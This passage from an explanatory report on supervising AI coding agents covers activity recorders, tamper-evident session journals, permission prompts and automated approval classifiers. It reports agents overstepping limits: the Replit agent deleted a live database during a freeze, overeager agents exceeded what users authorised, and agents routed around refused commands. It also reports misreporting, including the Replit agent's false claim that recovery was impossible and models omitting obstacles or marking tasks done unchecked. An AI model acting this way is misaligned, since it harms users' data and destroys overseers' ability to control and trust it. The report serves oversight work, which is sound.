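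The tool is still in development. According to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.25*, a page from the open-source project behind it, the tool can wrap Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI or any other command without changes to the agent. It records each process with its arguments, folder and exit status, the files created, written, renamed or deleted, and the network destinations. Live recording needs root privileges (full administrative rights over the machine), according to eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 0.2.14*. The recorder therefore has more privileges than the agent it records. Since it also copies decrypted conversations, its files need as much protection as the transcripts do.

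Bao and colleagues point out that AgentSight loses track of work that an unrelated program does later. For example, the line in the shell's configuration file runs when the developer next opens a terminal, in a process that did not descend from the agent. Their own tool, AgentLoupe, handles this by labelling the files an agent writes. Any process that later opens a labelled file inherits the label, which links that process to the original exchange with the model. Agent-Warden tracks files in a similar way but does not record the model's output.

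The overhead was up to 8% in AgentLoupe's tests and 3.5% in Agent-Warden's. The bigger worry is that labels can spread too far, until half the machine is attributed to one agent. Bao and colleagues have not yet measured how often their labels are wrong.

### ExecWeave: blind intervals and missing events

Kernel tracing is not available everywhere, and many supervisors lack the rights to use it. A simpler recorder can list the running processes and open connections at regular intervals. Wong and Chen (2026) built such a recorder for Linux, macOS and Windows in *ExecWeave*, with a separate `strace` version for Linux. The recorder that checks at intervals misses any process that starts and finishes between two checks.

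A process that starts at a random moment and lives for *L* milliseconds may fall between checks made every *T* milliseconds. The chance of catching it should be about *L*/*T*, or 100% if *L* is at least *T*. Wong and Chen measured the actual rate on Linux by starting short-lived processes at random points in the cycle, 30 times for each setting. The last column below gives this estimate for their settings.

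| Median lifetime of the process | Interval between checks | Times caught, out of 30 | Expected from *L*/*T* |
| -: | -: | -: | -: |
| 16 ms | 20 ms | 18 | 25 |
| 16 ms | 500 ms | 0 | 1 |
| 36 ms | 50 ms | 17 | 22 |
| 61 ms | 100 ms | 21 | 18 |
| 263 ms | 500 ms | 13 | 16 |
| 513 ms | 500 ms | 30 | 30 |

The recorder did noticeably worse than the ratio implies at the shortest intervals. Wong and Chen explain that scheduling delays can make the real gap between checks longer than the configured one. A supervisor therefore can't tell from the settings alone what the recorder will catch.

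Many agent commands are short enough for this to matter. *TraceLab* (2026), a study of coding agents' workloads, found that the median shell call in Claude's sessions took less than a second, and the processes inside a call can be much shorter than the call. The build script in the example ran for about a fifth of a second, so a recorder that checks every half-second would probably miss it.

A supervisor cannot conclude that a program didn't run just because the record doesn't show it. This is also true of more thorough recording methods, because audit buffers can overflow, file-change notifications can miss events, and a tracer follows only some processes and some calls. A missing entry is good evidence that something didn't happen only if the recorder was working throughout, covered that type of event and lost nothing.

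A missing event can also cause an agent to be blamed for changes it didn't make. ExecWeave has an optional feature that links a command in the transcript to a process on the machine. It searches a window of up to three seconds for processes that fit the command, and draws a link only if it finds exactly one. Suppose two agents each run a Python script at about the same moment, and the recorder misses the first agent's process. The tool can then link the first agent's command to the second agent's process, and attribute the second agent's file changes to the first. Wong and Chen produced this kind of error in a controlled test. They label every such link as inferred and not causal, but a reader may still take a line on a diagram as proof.

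Checking at intervals can also slow commands down considerably. On three workloads with many files and short processes, ExecWeave's portable recorder increased the running time by a median of 62%, 85% and 409%. The 409% increase was on a job that normally took a tenth of a second, so much of it was probably the time needed to start the recorder. But the longest job still went from about four seconds to nearly seven. These figures don't allow a fair comparison with AgentSight's 2.9%, which was measured on agent sessions that include long waits for the model.

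### Events without a stated purpose

A complete list of file changes does not show which changes the developer wanted. In the hidden-damage tests, Claude Code accepted the changes in three of the 11 projects even though it had the list. One deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. Claude Code noted the deletion but took it for a normal part of deployment. It might have been normal in another project, so recognizing it as wrong required knowing what the developer wanted.

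Fixed rules have the same weakness. Bühler and colleagues wrote rules that raised an alert when an agent took actions such as reading a private key or changing files outside its project. They tested the rules in 50 sessions. In 18 of these, the agent carried out a harmful instruction that the researchers had planted. The rules caught 14 of the 18 and raised no false alarms. The other four involved a change to a setting inside the project, which would do harm only if the agent later uploaded code. The recorder could record the change, but no general rule flagged it because developers make the same change for good reasons.

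The low-level record is more useful alongside the transcript. Bühler and colleagues reviewed 88 combinations of task and model in which every run had passed its tests. They found activity unrelated to the task in 16 of them, most often contact with an online service. The reviewers worked mainly from lists of commands, files and hosts, and turned to the transcript when they could not tell what the agent had been trying to do.

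### Changes on other machines

A local recorder can't see what a command changes on another machine. *ShellVis* (2026), which describes a tool for testing shell scripts safely, gives the example of a script that asks a database server to delete a user's account. On the developer's machine, a system-call trace would show a program start, connect to the server and exit. A request that only looked up the account could leave an almost identical trace. Neither request has to change a local file, so snapshots and file notices could show nothing.

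AgentSight's decrypted stream does not solve this because it is designed to capture the agent's conversation with the model, not every message that other programs send. The transcript may contain the request if the agent wrote it out in a command, but not if a script composed it. Even the full text of the request would show only what the agent asked for. The server might have refused the request, deleted only the account, or deleted other records too.

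Wong and Chen note that the same applies to hosted models and tools on remote servers, whose inner workings are invisible unless the provider supplies its own records. To find out what happened to the account, a supervisor has to check the database or the server's log. If the service keeps no log, the supervisor may be able to establish that the account is gone but not which request removed it.

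## Making a session journal that can be searched and trusted

An afternoon's work with an agent can leave a transcript, a hook log, a terminal recording and a system-call trace, each in its own format. A supervisor who wants to know which session changed a file last month would have to search them all and match the results by hand. A session journal combines these sources into a lasting, searchable record in time order. Its readers also need reasons to trust it, because they often consult it when they have forgotten the session or never saw it.

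Even the person who started the agent is often in that position. In *Soei*, Khan and Kumar K S (2026) studied 45 sessions that Khan ran with GitHub Copilot's agent between April and October 2026. Khan returned to a session after more than half an hour of inactivity 195 times, with a median gap of two and a half hours.

### What to record

For the session with the failing build, a journal might contain these lines (the details are invented):

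```
session 7f2c, harness version 3.5.33
10:13:58  instruction  developer: "the build fails, fix it"
10:14:01  request      model requested: A; model that answered: A
10:14:06  approval     developer allowed cargo build
10:14:07  start        cargo build (call 12)
10:14:12  file write   build-script-build wrote /home/user/.bashrc
10:14:15  finish       cargo build (call 12), exit status 0
10:21:40  commit       9f3e2c1, changes src/parser.rs
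```

No single recorder captures all of this. The approval comes from exported telemetry, the file write from a system-call trace, the commit (a saved version of the project) from Git, and most of the rest from the transcript. With these records in one sequence, a reviewer can trace the edit of the shell's configuration file back to the instruction and the approval that led to it.

The journal needs separate lines for the start and finish of an action because some actions fail. In Khan's sessions, 40 of the 3,548 edits the agent requested (1.1%) never succeeded. A journal that logged only requests would list those 40 as changes to the code. Soei, the recorder Khan and Kumar K S built, first marks an edit as proposed and then as acknowledged, rejected or timed out.

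Version numbers matter because the same instruction can lead to different actions after an update. The research assistant in *K-Dense BYOK* logs the model used for each action, but not the versions of the assistant itself, Python or the software libraries. A reader can therefore see what ran but may not be able to reproduce the result.

Several recent proposals set out what a journal should contain. Hou and colleagues, whose comparison of transcripts and gateway logs appeared earlier, propose a common set of fields for each model request. *Agentic process evidence* (Kainan and Hershman, 2026) specifies a session log and a signed statement linking it to a commit. Kainan and Hershman work at JFrog, which sells software for storing and distributing programs. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes an open-source recorder that saves each run as a folder of ordinary files.

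| Proposal | Record of each action | Approvals | Link to the result | Stage |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Hou and colleagues | Time, status, retries, cost, and the model requested and used | No field | A field for the commit or other outcome, which existing logs do not fill | Proposed fields and a small prototype |
| Soei | Type of action, whether it succeeded, and coded file names, without the text of commands | No field described | Sessions linked through the files they wrote and read | Prototype, tested on one developer's sessions |
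| Agentic process evidence | Prompts, tool calls with arguments and results, and the agent's replies | Optional names of the people who reviewed the work | A signed statement naming the commit and its session logs | Specification, with no reported use |
| NovaFabric | Model calls, tool calls, and file and network events | Optional file of human approvals | Links from each run to the data it used and produced | Released software |
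| *K-Dense BYOK* | Tool, inputs, time, model, and fingerprints of the files read and written | No field described | Each file linked to the step that produced it | Released in beta |

The approvals column is the weakest. Kainan and Hershman require the name of an accountable owner, but reviewers' names are optional, and a reviewer who accepted the finished commit may never have seen the individual commands. To show who allowed a particular command, a supervisor will usually have to add that information from the harness's telemetry.

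The record of which model answered is another weak point. Kainan and Hershman provide one field for the model that the harness requested and another for the model that answered, which would expose the mismatch that Hou and colleagues found. But both fields are optional, and a recorder can fill in the second only if it knows which model answered.

NovaFabric treats its folder of files as the authoritative record and uses databases as indexes for searching it. If an index becomes corrupted, the software can rebuild it from the files, which takes some time but loses no evidence. Soei stores each event's position in the original log, so a reader who doubts an entry can look up its source.

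### Linking a session to a commit

Developers investigating a fault in the code usually start from a commit. Git records who made the commit and what it changed, but normally not which agent session produced it. Hou and colleagues found that neither gateway logs nor transcripts recorded this link by default. They also point out that a commit may come hours after the session's last request and some sessions never produce one.

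Software can try to reconstruct the link by comparing times, branches and the names of changed files. Khan and Kumar K S tested a related guess, that two sessions belong together if one starts within ten minutes of the other's end. Of the 24 pairs in which a later session read a file that an earlier one had written, the rule found only six. The median time between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days.

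Their comparison also has a weakness, because it identifies files by location. If the developer rewrote a file between the two sessions, the method would still connect the sessions. Fingerprints of the files' contents would avoid this error, but the prototype did not yet use them.

Kainan and Hershman's design creates the link when the work is finished:

1. Software attached to the harness writes a log for each session and copies it to a separate store.
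2. When the developer or the agent makes a commit, the software identifies the sessions that edited its files.
3. It writes a statement that contains the commit's identifier and the location and fingerprint of each session log.
4. It signs the statement with a key that the agent's tools cannot reach, and stores it with the logs.

A reviewer can then trace a commit back to the sessions behind it. If a tool turns out to be compromised, they can also find every session that used it and the commits those sessions affected.

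Developers often rewrite their local commits before sharing them, which changes the commits' identifiers. Kainan and Hershman therefore recommend waiting to make the statement until the commit reaches the team's main branch. A small team could get much of the benefit by putting the session identifier in the commit message, although that depends on people or their tools doing it every time.

A link to a commit covers only part of a session's work. In the build example, it would miss the edit to the shell's configuration file. Sessions that end without a commit can also change things, so the journal needs links to files as well. Even a correct link applies to the whole commit and doesn't show which lines the agent wrote and which the developer wrote. Kainan and Hershman leave that question for later work.

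### A hash chain with three entries

A journal kept as ordinary text is easy to search but also easy to alter. A hash chain makes alterations detectable. It uses a hash function, *H*, the kind of calculation that also produces a file's fingerprint. Changing even one character of the text gives a different code. Each entry's code depends on the entry itself and on the code before it:

```
h(i) = H(h(i-1), entry(i))
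```

The chain begins with a fixed value, h(0). Soei uses this formula with SHA-256, a standard hash function. Before hashing, it puts each entry into a fixed layout so that differences in spacing do not change the code.

Suppose a journal has three entries:

```
entry(1)  developer: "clear out the old test data"
entry(2)  agent ran: rm -r data/          exit status 0
entry(3)  agent: "I removed the old test data."
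```

The agent deleted the whole data folder instead of the old test data inside it. Someone later changed entry 2 to `rm -r data/old/`, which makes the command look correct. To check the journal, a program recalculates each entry's code from the entry and the previous entry's stored code, then compares the result with the code stored for that entry. The codes below are invented and shorter than real ones, which have 64 characters.

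| State of the journal | Stored h(1) | Stored h(2) | Stored h(3) | Result of the check |
| :- | :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Original | 3f9a | b207 | 51ce | Passes |
| Entry 2 edited | 3f9a | b207 | 51ce | Fails at entry 2, where the program now gets 8d14 |
| Entry 2 edited and h(2) replaced | 3f9a | 8d14 | 51ce | Fails at entry 3, where the program now gets e660 |
| Entry 2 edited, h(2) and h(3) replaced | 3f9a | 8d14 | e660 | Passes |

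Replacing one code moves the mismatch to the next entry, because h(3) depends on h(2). To hide an edit, someone must therefore replace every code from the edited entry to the end. The chain is then consistent again, and nothing in the file shows that it was edited.

Khan and Kumar K S changed one entry in the middle of a chain of 42,398, and their software detected the change. The chain can therefore catch a simple edit or accidental damage, but the test is little evidence that it would catch someone who has full control of the file and can recalculate the rest of the chain. Their prototype wrote the entire chain in 0.45 seconds on a laptop, so rebuilding five months of history would take about as long.

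The chain also cannot show that the recorder logged every event. If a hook crashes after entry 2 and misses three commands, the next event it logs becomes entry 3 and the check passes. Removing entries from the end also leaves a valid chain. Some gaps can be detected, such as a command with a start but no finish. NovaFabric adds a file that counts the dropped events it detects, but this does not reveal a session that was never recorded.

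A valid chain also does not mean that an entry was true when the recorder wrote it. If a harness logs the model it requested and a different model answers, the chain preserves the wrong name. In the example above, entry 3 accurately records what the agent said, but the statement is false. Kainan and Hershman make the same point about signatures, which show who produced a record but not whether it is complete or correct.

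### Anchors and copies outside the machine

A supervisor can guard against a rebuilt chain by giving the journal's latest code to someone else, which is called anchoring. In the example, they might email 51ce to a colleague at the end of the day. If the journal later ends in e660, the colleague can tell that someone has changed it. An anchor covers every entry up to that point but none after it, so if a journal is anchored once a day, someone could change up to a day's entries without being detected.

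An anchor also cannot restore the original journal. The colleague would know that the journal had changed, but not which entry was different or what it used to say. To find out, they would need a copy of the entries on another machine, preferably one that receives each entry as the recorder writes it. The copy also protects against accidental loss. The log in *K-Dense BYOK*, for example, is a text file in the project folder. The agent has no tool made for writing to it, but its commands run with the researcher's permissions, so a careless clean-up command could delete the log.

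NovaFabric offers three further kinds of proof. A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular secret key signed the record. A timestamp from a timestamping service shows that the record existed in that form by a certain time. An entry in a separate append-only log shows whether the signature came before or after others.

Each proof depends on something the reader has to trust. Anyone can create a key, so a signature identifies a person only if the reader knows whose key it is. Anyone can also set up a timestamping service and sign whatever time they like. NovaFabric therefore describes a timestamp as "unanchored" unless the reader has told it which services to trust. The separate log is a local database by default, and its latest state has no outside witness, so its owner could in principle rebuild it too.

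The software that checks the proofs can also be wrong. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reports that NovaFabric's server used to accept altered export files as valid, and that a fault in its timestamp check let through signatures it could not verify. Version 0.107 fixed both. A team that expects to rely on a journal in a dispute should alter a copy and see whether the software rejects it.

Cloud services such as Amazon's offer write-once storage, which prevents anyone, even the account's owner, from changing or deleting a file until a set date. NovaFabric can store its records this way, which suits a company that may have to answer to outsiders. For a developer working alone, an automatic copy on another machine is probably more useful than any of the signatures, because lost files and missing events are more likely than forgery.

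### Notes that the agent writes

Many agents keep a to-do list or progress file, and nearly all end with a summary. These notes are much easier to read than a log of tool calls and may contain the only explanation of why the agent chose one approach over another. But they are the supervised agent's own claims, and an incident in July 2025 provides some of the clearest evidence against relying on them.

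Jason Lemkin, a software entrepreneur, was building an application on Replit, an online service with its own coding agent. The agent deleted his live database during a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes. Fortune (2025) reports that, when Lemkin questioned it, the agent admitted running commands without authorisation and ignoring an instruction to wait for human approval. It also said it had panicked when its queries returned nothing. The model produced this last explanation after the event, and no log entry could confirm it.

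According to Lemkin's posts, quoted in the AI Incident Database, the agent then told him that a rollback (a return to an earlier saved state) was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. He tried the rollback anyway and it worked. Nothing in the agent's messages showed that its report of the deletion was accurate but its claim about recovery was not. If Lemkin had believed it, he might have given up on data he could still restore.

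A list of saved versions kept by the database service would have been better evidence than the agent's answer, and testing a rollback on a copy would have been better still. According to a description quoted in The Stack, Replit's rollback covers both database changes and the context of the conversation with the AI, so restoring the data could have removed part of the record of how it was lost. A supervisor should save a copy of the session elsewhere before restoring anything.

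Newer models still give incomplete reports. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reported that in two tests the new models more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. They scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most other alignment tests. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, describes both models as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce the omissions.

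The company had already dropped plans to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* gives as one reason that the model sometimes did not accurately report what it had or had not done.

An omission in an agent's summary is harder to catch than a false statement, because the reader has no claim to check. A journal can help by listing every error beside the summary, such as the one the harness returns when the agent tries to open a missing file. Most errors will be harmless, since agents often try something, fail and find another way. But an error with no later success is a good reason to check whether the agent finished that part of the task.

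A journal can check to-do lists in a similar way. Khan and Kumar K S looked at 322 items that the agent had marked as complete after editing files. For 186 of them (57.8%), the log contained no test, build, trial run or other check between the edit and the mark. Some of these items may have been checked later, so the share that was never checked may be lower. They also estimate that 23.4% of exchanges with code edits (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%) ended without a check after the last edit, where an exchange runs from one instruction to the next.

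Those figures come from one developer and one product. Khan also decided what counted as a check, and the rate depended heavily on that decision. The first version of the rules put the share of unchecked exchanges at 42.1%, largely because it did not count informal checks such as running the edited script. The prototype detects that a check ran but not whether it passed, so it can count a failed test as verification. It also misses any testing the developer did outside the agent.

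*K-Dense BYOK* keeps the agent's notes and the log of its actions as two linked records. The agent writes hypotheses, methods, observations and decisions in a notebook. It corrects an entry by adding a new one, and the old entry stays visible with a line through it. The application writes the log by monitoring the agent's tool calls and comparing files before and after each command.

The log labels a link between an action and a file as "observed" when the application detected it, "inferred" when another action might have caused the change, and "declared" when the only evidence is the agent's statement. Later steps never upgrade a "declared" label. The workspace also warns the reader when a note cites a file that has changed since the agent wrote the note. This makes it possible to keep the agent's explanations without treating them as proof.

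### Secrets, private data and retention

A more complete journal can do more harm if it leaks. Khan and Kumar K S searched the raw logs of the 45 sessions for text that looked like passwords or access keys, and found it in 1,326 records from 16 sessions. Some matches were probably harmless, but 208 had the distinctive format of an access token. Those 208 contained only five different tokens, which shows that a single secret can end up in many records. Only 44 of the 1,326 records were prompts from the developer, and the rest were the agent's messages and the arguments of its tool calls.

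One way to keep secrets out of a session journal is to store only a short list of approved fields. Soei leaves out prompts, messages, the text of commands and their output, and replaces file names with codes. A search of the resulting journal found no secrets. But a supervisor can learn only when the agent ran a command and whether it succeeded, not what the command was, so they would still need the raw transcript for any serious investigation.

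NovaFabric keeps the full text of prompts and replies and tries to remove secrets by searching for known patterns. This search can miss passwords, several kinds of access key and most personal data. Under NovaFabric's design rules, recording full text should be optional, but Seyedkazemi Ardebili acknowledges that the software does not yet follow that rule and advises users to treat every record as containing complete conversations.

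Sensitive data has to be redacted before the recorder calculates an entry's hash. If a password or key gets into a hash chain, removing it later makes the check fail, as any other edit would. In write-once storage, nobody can remove it until the retention period ends. The supervisor's best remedy is to cancel the password or key so that the stored copy no longer works.

A more flexible arrangement keeps the full text in one place and puts only its fingerprint in the chain. The supervisor can then delete the text without breaking the chain. Kainan and Hershman's signed statements work similarly and remain valid after someone deletes the session logs they refer to. Anyone who still has a copy of a log can prove that it matches the original. A fingerprint alone does not protect a short text such as a password, because an attacker can calculate the fingerprints of likely passwords until one matches.

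The journal can also show how developers use the agent, including how often they retry a task, how much they spend and when they stop work. Hou and colleagues warn that managers could use such figures to rank or monitor staff. They recommend that developers choose whether to take part, that reports cover groups large enough to hide individuals, and that companies rule out using the data to judge individual performance.

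Storage costs little by comparison. Five months of Khan's transcripts came to 76 MB, and Soei's version without the text to 15 MB. It is harder to decide how long to keep each part. A week is too short, since half of the reuse between sessions in Khan's data came more than 8.8 days after the agent wrote the file. A sensible compromise is to delete the full text after a few months and keep the times, results, approvals and commit links for as long as the code is in use. A legal minimum period or a dispute may require keeping the records longer. NovaFabric lets an administrator place a legal hold on records, which blocks their deletion until someone with sufficient rights releases it.

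## Approving actions before they run

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) found permission prompts in 15 of the 21 deployed agent systems it examined in April 2026. But a prompt helps only if the person answering it judges the command correctly, and there is now good evidence that people who answer many prompts approve dangerous commands along with safe ones.

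### How a permission prompt works

In Claude Code's Manual mode, which Anthropic describes in its guide to permission modes, a tool call goes through these steps:

1. The model requests a call, such as the shell command `git push origin main`.
2. The harness compares the call with rules that the user or an administrator has set. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule forces a prompt.
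3. If no rule matches, the permission mode decides. Manual mode lets the agent read the project's files but stops it before most file edits, shell commands and network requests.
4. The terminal shows the command or the proposed edit, and the agent waits.
5. The supervisor allows the call once, allows it and tells the harness not to ask again about similar calls, or refuses it.

Deny rules apply in every mode, but they match a command as written, so a different command with the same effect can get past them. Refusing a request may also block only that command, because the agent can look for another way to do the task. The prompt has one button for refusing, which doesn't distinguish between rejecting a particular command and ruling out the action altogether. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), one developer described refusing several requests from Codex, which then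 stopped asking and continued by another route. The developer could not tell whether the new route respected the limits they had tried to set.

The supervisor also needs to know what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of `make clean && make`, which should delete the old build and make a new one. In one project, the `clean` step deletes only the build folder, but in another it deletes the source code and the project's Git history. The approval prompt is the same in both, so the supervisor would have to open the file that defines `clean` to answer it properly. Prompts with too little information played a part in 31 of the 290 reports of file misuse described earlier.

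### How people answer

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission prompts, according to figures Anthropic published in August 2026. They reject 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans the agent submits for approval.

Most commands are harmless, so even a careful supervisor would approve nearly all of them, and the 97% approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading. The comparison with plans is also weaker than it looks. In Claude Code, users ask for changes to a plan by choosing "No, keep planning", so many of the rejections probably came from people who wanted a different design and saw no danger.

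People's settings are better evidence that they tire of approval prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands to run without a prompt. Many of these rules cover every command that starts with `python` or `node`, which in practice lets the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that turns off nearly all prompts.

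Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them, and 21% said they approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

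More than three-quarters of the same people said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 56% said they would never grant root access. These rules are sensible, but they help only when the prompt shows that they apply. A user can easily spot `sudo` in a command but could miss a script that reads a password file, because it looks like any other script. The answers are also self-reported, from volunteers the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media, so actual behaviour may be less careful.

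### The study of 1,053 testers

To test whether people pay attention to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study in a purpose-built environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the text had changed.

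The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. Claude Code's automated check, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic gives the totals and the number of cases in which the testers and auto mode disagreed. The other figures below come from subtracting these.

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
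| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Auto mode and the testers together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so a second check by someone clicking through prompts adds very little.

The share of the commands that testers caught also fell during a session, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed level.

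The study is good evidence that a prompt does not guarantee attention, but its 13.6% figure does not show what share of dangerous commands developers catch at work. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose if the files disappeared and did not know the code well enough to notice that a command was out of place. A developer with a live database at risk would probably do better. But the testers may also have caught more than developers would at work, because the commands were clearly dangerous, whereas an agent's real mistakes often look like ordinary work, and people who know they are being evaluated may take more care than usual.

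The fall from 17% to 5% should also be treated with some caution. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether the vendor placed the commands at random. If it did not, the group with 50 or more prompts may have contained more people who approve prompts quickly. Fatigue is still the most likely explanation, since it fits what Salerno and colleagues heard in their interviews. But even early in a session, testers approved five out of six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer prompts may help less than its advocates hope, unless the remaining prompts also contain more information.

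Anthropic also does not say how often the testers or auto mode refused harmless commands in this study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

Two other comparisons support the same conclusion. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harmful actions that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode. However, users had chosen their own modes and may have used them for different work. Salerno and colleagues also cite an experiment by Yan, in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Participants explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond the agent's task. Rules they wrote in advance did even worse than action-by-action approval, and they set most of these rules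 to "ask", which postponed the decision.

### How the automated check works

In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, decides whether to approve actions in place of the supervisor. Reading files and editing them inside the project normally go ahead without its review, on the reasoning that version control will show the edits. The user's rules still apply, except that the harness ignores very broad allow rules, which would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

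The classifier receives the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and the project's standing instructions, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives two reasons for leaving these out: an agent's explanation could lead the classifier to approve an action it would otherwise block, and a tool's output might contain instructions planted by an outsider. But without this information, if the agent cancels "job abc123", the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the ID in a search or made it up.

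Each action that reaches the classifier goes through up to two stages:

1. A fast first stage answers yes or no without reasoning. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the first stage blocks the action, the second examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives a reason and usually looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. In one case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt, and the user decided what to do next.

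In March 2026, Anthropic measured the error rates on three sets of actions: 10,000 tool calls from its own staff's work; 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised; and 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders.

| Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
| :- | -: | -: |
| Harmless staff actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed | 6.6% | 17% |
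| Attempts to send out data missed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false alarms and some of the correct alarms. The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary supervision, but it is based on only about nine misses, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the shared history, but the classifier treats it as permitted because it looks related to the request. Anthropic tried rewording the instructions but found no wording whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

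### Error rates over 10,000 actions

Out of 10,000 benign actions, the first stage would flag 850. The second would clear 810 of them, leaving 40 blocked and 9,960 running without interruption. A false block usually leads to one retry. At this rate, false alarms alone would reach the limit of 20 after about 5,000 actions in a session, although they are likely to cluster around features of a project that the classifier gets wrong.

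The number of dangerous actions that get through depends on how many the agent attempts. Suppose the 10,000 benign actions came with ten overeager ones. The check would block about eight of the ten and miss about two. The supervisor would find about 48 blocked actions on the list, 40 of them harmless. If people had answered a prompt for every action and caught 13.6% of the bad ones, as the testers did, they would have stopped one or two of the ten.

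These calculations are rough because they combine rates from different sets of actions. The classifier has also changed since March, when it ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It now uses Sonnet 5 by default, and it receives a list of what is at risk before a command that would discard uncommitted work runs.

### Whether to replace the prompts

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) argue that automating approvals improves safety as well as convenience, because constant prompts push users into worse habits. Some users turn off all restrictions, some write rules that allow nearly everything, and others approve commands they don't understand. The researchers found that one colleague's settings always allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with no restrictions.

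Auto-review sends requests to leave Codex's sandbox to a separate agent instead of the user. In a sample of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no approval. Auto-review approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. Codex found a safer way to continue after four of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other three. With manual approval, all 720 would have interrupted someone. In a separate test on artificial overeager actions, Auto-review denied 90.3%.

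Wang and colleagues argue for keeping people involved. A request such as "fix this bug" does not contain everything the user wants, and no model can recover what the request leaves out. For instance, only the user knows that a folder with a dull name holds the sole copy of some results. The classifier's mistakes about consent support this argument. Wang and colleagues also cited industry practice, noting that none of the 21 systems they studied used a model to check actions against the user's intentions. That point is already out of date, because Anthropic and OpenAI now both offer something very close to such a check.

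The disagreement is partly about which kind of supervisor to compare auto mode with. Anthropic says that auto mode is a large improvement for someone who has turned prompts off, but "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully. It still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Supervisors can combine the two approaches, because an ask rule forces a prompt even in auto mode. For example, they could have Claude Code ask before every `git push` and leave the rest to the classifier. That seems the best arrangement for most people, provided they keep the list of ask rules short enough to read each prompt.

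### Default settings in late 2026

By late November 2026, Anthropic had extended the auto-mode default from most paid plans to every plan, for interactive sessions in the terminal and in the VS Code editor (from version 2.1.283). Sessions at some organisations that handle US health data start in Manual mode instead, as do scripted runs in recent versions. Nobody is present to approve calls during a scripted run, so the harness denies any call that needs approval unless a rule or another program allows it. Users can press Shift+Tab to change modes, and the status bar shows which one is active.

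Codex relies more on its sandbox. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as it stood in June 2026, Codex can by default read files, edit the project and run commands in it without asking. It has no network access by default, and asks before connecting to the network or editing files outside the project. OpenAI recommends read-only access for folders without version control. The user answers the prompts unless they turn on Auto-review.

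OpenAI has changed some of this since. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI's Cyber-Safety Model*, reports that in August Auto-review became the default reviewer, where available, for sessions that use one of OpenAI's cybersecurity models. OpenAI has also retired `untrusted`, a stricter setting under which Codex asked for approval before running any command not known to be a safe read (Vaughan, *Codex CLI Permission Hardening*, 2026).

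The default settings of Claude Code and Codex would treat the earlier build command differently. In Claude Code, the classifier would receive `cargo build` and the request to fix the build, which give little reason to block the command. The script could then edit the shell's configuration file, unless the user had also set up a sandbox. In Codex, the sandbox should stop the edit, because the file is outside the project. If Codex then asked to run the build outside the sandbox, the supervisor would again have to judge the words `cargo build`. Auto-review would apply only at that stage, since it does not review actions that the sandbox already allows (OpenAI, *Auto-review*).

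### Approving plans and stages

A supervisor can approve a plan instead of judging each command. People push back on plans more often, perhaps because a plan is written in ordinary language, arrives before the work starts and concerns something they care about. In Claude Code, the first option on the plan approval screen also switches the session to auto mode, so accepting the plan quickly also sets how closely the user will supervise the work. Users who want to check each edit have to choose the second option.

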